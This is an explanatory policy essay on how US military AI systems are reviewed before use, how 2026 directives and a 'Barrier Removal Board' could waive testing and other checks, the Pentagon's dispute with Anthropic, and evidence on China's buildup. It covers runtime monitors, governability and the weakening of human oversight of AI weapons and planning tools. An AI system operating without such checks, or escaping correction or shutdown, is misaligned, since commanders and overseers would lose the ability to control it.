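# Do Rivals' Military Buildups Justify Less Review of Military AI?

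## What reviews does a US military AI system pass before it is used?

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, in planning operations and in ordinary office work. An AI system must pass legal, technical and policy reviews before the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) develops, fields or updates it. American defence leaders argue that competition with China leaves little time for slow reviews. Critics answer that haste weakens human judgement over the use of force and makes a crisis harder to control. Different people carry out these reviews, and only some of the reviews are based on law, but both sides tend to talk about "review" as if it were one thing.

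### Weapons, planning aids and office software

The reviews a system must pass depend first on what it does. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action from an operator. Such weapons are older than the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably meets the definition, as Just Security noted in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

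A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments to a person, who then decides. It does not fire weapons itself. The AI company Anthropic has stated that US security agencies use its language models for intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Service added that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

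Some military AI is for general office work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot programme in which software will help the department handle the classification of its own documents. A mistake there could expose a secret, but it would not launch a missile.

Arguments about military AI often confuse two kinds of speed. Fielding speed is how quickly a system moves from development into soldiers' hands, which takes weeks to years. Decision speed is how quickly a force moves from seeing something to acting on it, which takes seconds to hours. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, reacts within seconds regardless of how long the Navy spent testing it. A chatbot might be fielded within a few weeks of the contract, then used by staff officers who deliberate for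 a day. Review slows fielding but barely affects decision speed, except where a reviewer insists on a design that makes the weapon wait for a person.

### The checks that most systems face

For a weapon, the first check is a legal review. Lawyers examine whether a proposed purchase or modification is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. For instance, they consider whether troops can direct the weapon at military targets and whether it would cause needless suffering. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the heads of the military services to ensure that weapons with autonomous functions receive this review, and cites two older Pentagon directives. The legal review is therefore a non-statutory requirement, meaning a rule the Pentagon made for itself and can drop without Congress. If the Pentagon dropped it, the law of war would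 still bind American forces, but weapons would no longer have to be checked against it in advance.

Developmental testing comes next, although in practice it overlaps with design. The programme's engineers and testers find out whether the system does what its designers specified, and how it fails when it doesn't. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the work and sets the standards. For software that learns from data, the Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists some unusual measurements, including emergent behaviour and "calibrated trust", which is roughly whether operators rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. A second department guidebook (2025), on autonomous systems, recommends adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a separate safety mechanism monitors the system and intervenes if it leaves agreed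 limits. The guidebooks are only advisory, but Directive 3000.09, which is also Pentagon policy, requires testing for weapons.

In operational test and evaluation, people independent of the developer try the system under realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who will operate it and with someone playing the enemy. Congress requires this stage by law for major weapons programmes. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars such a programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until initial operational testing is complete. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a contractor's employees may not run the operational tests of a system they worked on, and tests that consist only of computer simulation do not count. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards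 and approves the test plans of major programmes.

The statute covers only major programmes, a category that depends largely on cost, so it will usually miss AI that is built into a cheap drone or bought as a software licence. Pentagon policy fills part of this gap. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of weapons with autonomous functions, however they are acquired, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the testers may not be able to keep up. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the test office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

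Software must also obtain an authorization to operate before it may run on a military network. A designated official weighs the security risks, such as unpatched flaws or weak control over who can log in, and signs to accept them. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, Congress requires federal agencies to secure their information systems, but the executive branch designed the authorization procedure and can change it. Because this review covers only security, a program can pass it and still give bad advice about targets.

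The Pentagon's AI ethics policy serves mainly as a standard that the other checks are supposed to apply. The Secretary of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most concrete because it calls for the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Under Directive 3000.09, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer works with the research under secretary to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". A secretary can withdraw the principles, which began as a secretary's memorandum.

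### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

The remaining check is senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. This is the check people usually have in mind when they talk about rules for killer robots. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it in January 2023. Senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon that President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026, but no replacement appears to be public yet.

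A weapon that needs senior review must be approved before formal development and again before fielding. For most programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding makes the weapon available for operational use, not just for tests, exercises or experiments. Each approval requires the agreement of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official, who is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

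At the first point, the officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends (or stop or ask for instructions if it can't), and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second point, testing has to show how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that programmers can change it fast enough to correct bad behaviour discovered later. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use, and the final legal review must be complete.

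Much of the senior review consists of checking the earlier checks, but it also gives people outside the programme a chance to refuse approval. The standard they apply allows some risk, because the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

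Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, provided they have no mode intended for autonomous use;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as an operator supervises and the targets are objects rather than people;
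- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The third exemption was added in 2023 and has no equivalent in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) loosely describes senior review as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", but the current directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons. An exempt weapon still goes through legal review and testing, and under Pentagon acquisition guidance, programmes are supposed to record why the exemption applies.

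The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, autonomous systems that are not weapons, and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add another, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

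#### What "human judgment" means

Engineers must design every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has deliberately not given the phrase a fixed definition. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explained that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. This flexibility is sensible, because a rule that suits a gun shooting down missiles over open sea would be reckless in a city. But without a fixed definition, outsiders have little basis for judging a decision, and programme managers can't easily predict what will pass.

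A commander can satisfy the phrase by assessing the situation and deciding to send the weapon, which may then find and attack targets by itself, without a person approving each shot. The think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop", the usual expression for a person who chooses every target, never appears in Pentagon policy. In mid-2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule.

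#### Changes, waivers and the missing count

A weapon's software changes after it enters service, so the directive requires retesting and, for larger changes, a new senior review. After initial operational testing, any further change must be tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. If the change gives the weapon a new "operating state", the test director can order additional tests of how it behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The senior review must be repeated, at both review points, if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval. A routine patch would need retesting but not a new senior review. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference, so someone has to judge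 whether a change qualifies.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who would otherwise sign. The 2012 directive did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review, but the 2023 version has no such exception. However, the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews and the testing rules appear elsewhere in the directive, in provisions the waiver clause does not mention. On a plain reading, a waiver removes the senior review and its checklist, but legal review and testing are still required.

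The waiver is for cases where a system must be fielded quickly, and the exemption covers defensive weapons that must react faster than a person can. An official who wants to relax senior review in general because war is getting faster would need to explain which of these two provisions is inadequate.

Congress has so far required reports on this review process but has not written the process itself into law. A Senate committee approved text in June 2026 that would do so. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires it to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1066* calls for a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons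 that officials have approved, refused or granted a waiver, or are still reviewing. The 2026 act extended that list to legal reviews and any waivers of them.

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By August 2023, a senior official said that the process had started but that the details were classified. The department then declined to discuss any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). No later count appears to be public. The first yearly list was due at the end of 2025. Lawmakers wanted it unclassified but allowed a classified annex, as DefenseScoop (2024) noted while the measure was still a bill.

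If no weapon had to go through senior review, as stated in 2019, it is hard for critics to blame the review for years of delay or for supporters to credit it with catching anything. The requirement may have discouraged programmes from proposing autonomous weapons at all, or led them to choose designs that qualified for an exemption, but we can't tell whether it did from the fact that no weapon was reviewed.

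### A drone swarm and a strike planner go through the checks

Suppose an army brigade wants a swarm of armed drones to hunt tanks, and its headquarters wants a language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts strike plans for officers to approve.

| Check | Rests on | Drone swarm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Pentagon policy | Yes | Probably not, as it is not a weapon |
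| Developmental testing | Pentagon policy | Yes | Expected, with a guidebook to follow |
| Operational test and evaluation | Law for major programmes, policy for others | Yes, though probably not by law | Depends on how the Pentagon buys it |
| Authorization to operate | Security law plus executive procedure | Yes, for its networked software | Yes |
| AI ethics policy | Pentagon policy | Yes | Yes |
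| Senior review | Pentagon policy | Depends on who selects the targets | No |

Whether the swarm is exempt depends on the last row of the table. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the drones attack it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from both approvals. If the operator tells the drones to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley, the weapon is autonomous and needs both approvals, because the Department of Defense specifies that a type of target is not a "specific target group".

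The line between those two orders is blurry. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm that sets out after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, because the operator selected those tanks but the drones must now decide which tanks in the area they are. The 2012 directive came closer to an answer. It required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons would not choose targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 exemption does not include that requirement and depends only on whether the weapon has a mode intended for autonomous use.

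The word "intended" matters because the same drone can often operate with or without a person choosing its targets. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Used that way, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous. A commander who later wanted it to select targets without an operator would need specific approval first, even if the change only required a different software setting.

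The language model faces less review. It is not a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply, including its testing rules and its demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers systems and services bought through the defence acquisition system, so whether it applies depends largely on whether the department buys the model that way. The only review the model is certain to need is the authorization to operate, and the official who signs it assesses network security. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability.

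The Pentagon's reason for this arrangement is that a person still decides on every strike and answers for it under the law of war. That safeguard works if the officer has the time and information to disagree with the draft. Oddly, though, a headquarters can start using a model that shapes hundreds of strikes without the approvals that a single tank-hunting drone would need. If engineers connected the model's output directly to the launchers, so that no operator selected the targets, the combination would count as an autonomous weapon system and need both senior approvals.

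## How has US defence policy used competition with China to argue for speed?

Most of these checks rest on Pentagon policy, so a secretary of defence who finds them too slow can shorten or drop many of them without asking Congress. Since at least 2018, officials in both Trump administrations and the Biden administration have cited China as a reason to adopt military AI faster. For most of that time, they promised speed and safeguards in the same documents. In January 2026, the current secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

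### Speed and safeguards side by side, 2018 to 2024

The Pentagon completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. Its officials warned that heavy Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. This gave them a reason to spread working AI tools across the services quickly, through a new joint centre. They also said that some of the two countries' uses of AI raised questions about international norms and human rights, which gave them a reason to be more careful than China. They made military ethics and AI safety one of the strategy's five priorities and promised research into how to test AI systems.

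Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They predicted that the United States would beat technically advanced adversaries "only if it accelerates adoption" of AI in sensors, command systems, weapons and logistics. Schmidt later founded a think tank, SCSP, to continue the commission's work. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024) repeats the prediction and calls it "the theory of the case today" that US forces will not succeed without widespread AI, especially against China or Russia, though no war between such powers has tested this.

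The commissioners argued that the military needed testing to adopt AI quickly. If AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, they reasoned, commanders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia or China would obey one. According to the Congressional Research Service, other defence leaders have said that the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did, an argument that depends on what China is actually doing.

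In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who had reissued Directive 3000.09 that January, announced the Replicator initiative to counter what she called China's biggest advantage, mass: more ships, more missiles and more people. The Pentagon would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks promised to follow the department's existing approach to responsible AI, so any Replicator weapon that chose its own targets would still need senior review unless it was exempt. The deadline put pressure on that process, and the Associated Press reporter Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that it could lead to earlier decisions on such weapons.

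Harvard's Belfer Center credited Replicator with strengthening deterrence against China. It also thought that containing the risks depended on continued leadership from officials including the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both also have a role in senior review. This has a practical advantage, because the people pushing for speed know what the reviewers require, but it makes the reviewers less independent of the programme than their formal role suggests.

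In November 2023 the US Defense Department replaced its 2018 AI strategy with one subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, noted that the new strategy still required the services to follow security procedures and to review their policies on combining and classifying data.

President Biden extended the same approach to all national security agencies in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). He wrote that the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". He also tied the use of AI to the protection of human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A companion framework gave these commitments some force by prohibiting a few uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and requiring agencies to test and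 assess other high-impact uses.

### "Speed wins": Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders a six-page memorandum that serves as the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described the change as a race. He did not name China but wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy", and said the United States already leads them.

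This makes the argument harder to test than the older versions. Unlike catching up, staying ahead has no end point after which a country can ease off. Without a named rival, the reader also can't check how large the lead is or whether it is shrinking. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may be more specific.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to regard moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk or define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the memorandum is largely about offices that delay each other, so he could also have meant agreement among those offices. If he meant it as researchers do, he was saying that fielding a model late is a greater risk than fielding one that sometimes does the wrong thing. That is easy to defend for a tool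 that summarises emails and much harder for one that proposes targets, but he did not distinguish between them.

His seven "Pace-Setting Projects" include both kinds. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Agent Network develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in "hours not years", and Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Each project leader reports progress monthly and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

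Hegseth asked for figures on how fast these projects deploy, how short their operating cycles are, how much people use the resulting systems and how the systems affect missions, but not for a count of errors. A project leader whose future budget depends mainly on usage and mission impact has more reason to field a system early than to delay it over a fault that might never show up.

A serious argument for working this way is that commercial models improve so quickly that a model tested for a year would be out of date when it arrived. Hegseth therefore wanted vendors to supply their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Soldiers also find faults that testers miss, and a small team that hears about a fault within days can often fix it sooner than a large programme on a yearly schedule. But 30 days is little time to find out how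 a new model differs from the old one. Staff officers may have learned which of the old model's answers to distrust, and the new model may fail on different questions.

#### Testing among the "blockers"

In the passage "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth called for removing blockers to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, the sentence tells officials to remove whatever slows testing, but its closing words imply that testing is itself one of the policies that slow experimentation and fielding. Hegseth then told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

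To carry this out, he told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles upward for immediate decision. The Board can't waive operational testing for major programmes or basic security for federal networks, because Congress requires them. On its face, it can waive much of the rest, including developmental testing, operational testing of smaller programmes, the AI ethics principles and the Pentagon's rule that lawyers must examine a weapon in advance.

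It is less clear whether the Board could waive senior review. Directive 3000.09 gives that power to the deputy secretary, and Hegseth did not mention the directive. The official who runs the Board also oversees developmental testing and takes part in the senior review before development, so the same person is responsible for both upholding and removing some of the checks.

The memorandum sets no time limit on the Board's waivers and requires no published record of them. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, but Hegseth did not require a similar justification for removing a safeguard. Supporters could reasonably reply that a large bureaucracy already has plenty of people whose job is to say no, and that someone has to push for speed.

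#### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth titled his memorandum's passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, but did not repeal the five ethics principles of 2020. He barred models with ideological "tuning" and asked for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also required contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July.

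### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association called unprecedented. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

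Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled how far the government may go in punishing a supplier over its terms of use.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. In the Pentagon's view, elected leaders and the chain of command decide how the country fights, and a software company should not overrule them. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working during a war. This was a practical concern, because Claude helped to organise about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, according to NOTUS.

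The company's argument is that a developer knows where its model is unreliable and should be able to refuse uses for which the model isn't ready. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit. The law of war and constitutional rights still apply, but most of the detailed limits on military AI are rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself. If a contract permits every lawful use, the Pentagon has to rely on those internal rules in place of the company's safeguards, and many of them are the kind that the Barrier Removal Board can waive.

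### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", while competitors fielded AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name China or cite evidence for this claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places the memorandum within a wider agenda that includes keeping America's technological lead over China.

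The complaint that rivals are careless with AI goes back to the 2018 strategy, when officials used it to explain why America should lead on safety as well as adoption. Trump combined it with a complaint about American bureaucracy, which makes careful procedures at home look like a handicap against an opponent who has none. He did not consider that, even if rivals are careless, a military that fields AI with little oversight may also suffer more failures.

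Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from Biden's memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That is broadly right but overstates the difference between the two documents, since Biden also wanted faster adoption and Trump also ordered testing. The White House lists four "pillars": adoption and adaptation, which concern speed and supply, and assurance and accountability, which concern control.

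Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. He called for "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. A separate plan for computing resources was to include an AI test range. Common methods could save considerable time by letting one service rely on another's results instead of repeating the work.

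All this is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of testing as a "blocker". The two memoranda are consistent if he meant that officials should clear away obstacles to testing. If he meant that testing itself was in the way, Trump's order conflicts with his and takes precedence because it comes from the president. Trump told the secretary to revise the department's policies to match. He did not say how much testing is enough or what should happen when it conflicts with his order to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so officials still have to decide which barriers are unnecessary.

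Critics doubt that the safeguards will have much effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The administration was not dismantling every check on AI, however. Three days earlier, Trump had signed an order for a voluntary framework to assess the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). But assessing whether a model could help hackers gives a commander little information about whether it can draft a sound strike plan.

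Trump's memorandum also addresses the issue in the Anthropic dispute by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) flags this provision for the law firm's clients. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report each one in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Hegseth attached no comparable conditions to the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, so on paper an agency needs more documentation to keep a disfavoured supplier than the Board needs to waive a test.

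#### The missing update to Directive 3000.09

Trump gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, no updated text is public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, though the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public. Some members of Congress may know more, because the Pentagon has to notify the defence committees of any change. The public can't yet tell whether the new directive will shorten senior review, extend it or leave it unchanged.

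Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the deadline soon after Trump set it. In a letter to the Pentagon, he doubted that officials had analysed how changes might increase the risks to American troops, and he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also argued that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, in the hope that the host country would then restrict American bases or overflights. In this scenario, competition is a reason for more testing, because the rival is looking for faults that testers missed.

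DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted again that month that the department does not discuss individual reviews, which makes it difficult to judge whether the present rules are too slow. The public case for changing them has had to rely on general claims about bureaucracy.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Michael Horowitz were less worried than Gallego. Rounds told NOTUS that any AI policy could be out of date within six months and that its writers had to take adversaries' new capabilities into account. Horowitz said he had helped draft the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should put the central role of human decisions into law.

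Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive. The last two full versions were more than ten years apart, and regular reviews could correct definitions that no longer fit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposed one such correction, extending the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a killing, including software that directs other weapons. That would bring some AI planning tools under rules that now apply only to weapons. But a weapon may take several years to develop, and its programme manager could face different rules at each approval, so frequent revisions meant to speed things up might slow some programmes down.

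### What has changed in practice

The clearest change is to the staff who oversee testing. In May 2025, months before his AI memorandum, Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He gave efficiency as the reason and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller central office could in principle mean fewer rounds of comments on the same test plan. But it also leaves fewer independent people to notice when a test is too easy. The staff cut suggests that Hegseth's aim was not to get tests done sooner, since that aim would probably have led him to hire testers.

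The older safeguards were not working perfectly either. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a GAO finding that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Some of the safeguards that officials promised alongside speed were weaker in practice than in writing. This weakens the claim that careful review was slowing projects down, since a guideline can't delay a project much if the project doesn't follow it. It also suggests that leaving the rules in place may not be enough.

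The department's new software instruction shows that an order to move faster can still require review, since it aims to speed up the writing of code while keeping the checks. The chief information officer signed the instruction, on "Accelerated Mission Software", on 31 August 2026, and it took effect eight days later. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages teams to write code with AI and to reuse software across the department. But developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and put it through the same security tests as any other code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for safety or security, and teams must keep a record of the models they used.

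#### Delay as a risk to report

Hegseth took a different approach to counter-drone weapons. His directive of 28 September requires officials to treat any delay in handling a request for them as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that it also calls for a single approval process that would cut the time for authorizations to operate from months to days or weeks. The faster process is for systems that have already passed testing and validation. A joint task force will collect hazard assessments and technical data in one place, so that each base does not have to start its safety review from scratch. These are sensible ways to save time without learning less about the weapons.

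Officials must also record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrected copy, dated 5 November, keeps legal review but now sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. Vincent described no matching duty to record approvals that go wrong, so a reviewer will have to explain a refusal but may never have to explain approving a faulty jammer unless there is an accident.

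The case for speed is unusually strong for defences against drones. Unidentified drones have been flying over American bases and officials can count the incursions, so Hegseth did not need to predict what China might field in five years. That evidence supports approving drone defences faster, but it does not automatically justify faster approval of a language model that drafts strike plans.

#### A command for autonomous warfare

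Hegseth has also reorganised the offices that buy and operate uncrewed systems. In the summer he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a plan to connect operators directly with engineers and entrepreneurs and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

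Hegseth argued for the command mainly from the war in Ukraine. He said the lesson of the war was the need for a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. With Ukraine and the drones over American bases as further reasons, the case for speed no longer depends on China alone. If China turned out to be adopting military AI slowly, Hegseth could still defend much of his programme. But evidence from Ukraine about cheap drones does not show that China is ahead, or that the Pentagon should test its language models less.

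The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. A transitional team, Project Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to an initial operating capability, and a new command of this kind needs legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memorandum of 30 November in which the team's leaders planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. They wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

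Some of the people advising the US military on future technology also sell it. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI are co-directors of Project Meridian, which Hegseth set up to identify what the military will need to master next. They know the technology well, but their companies could gain if they recommend buying autonomous systems faster.

There appears to be no public record of what the Barrier Removal Board has waived, which is probably the largest gap in the evidence about the January memorandum. The Board might have only removed duplicate security forms, or it might have excused a targeting tool from realistic testing. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives senior review, but not every time the Board waives a testing rule or software approval. Until the department publishes a list, neither supporters nor critics can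 show how much time the Board has saved or what it has put at risk.

#### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon answers its critics by saying that people remain responsible. A defence official told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop and that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Trump likewise made commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use AI.

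This is a real safeguard, because an officer who may face punishment for an unlawful strike has a strong reason to question a doubtful recommendation. But the officer can be responsible for a strike without knowing how often the tool is wrong, or under what conditions. Someone has to find that out beforehand, and an officer with an hour to approve a plan can't do it alone. The department treats accountability as insufficient for its own programmers. Under the August instruction that Harper described, they are fully accountable for code written with AI but must still have it reviewed before they use it.

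## What is known about how fast China is adopting military AI?

American officials who cite China when arguing for speed have usually not shown how fast China is adopting military AI. There is plenty of evidence that China is building up its forces and has a strong AI industry, but much less about which AI systems its troops use. Knowing which systems they use matters most for deciding whether American reviews are too slow.

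### The general buildup

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile forces, is growing quickly by most measures. The Department of War's latest yearly survey, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), mostly covers 2024. It estimated that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an independent count, also estimated about 600, with more in production. Warhead production slowed in 2024. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might feel less threatened by the United States than it did around 2021.

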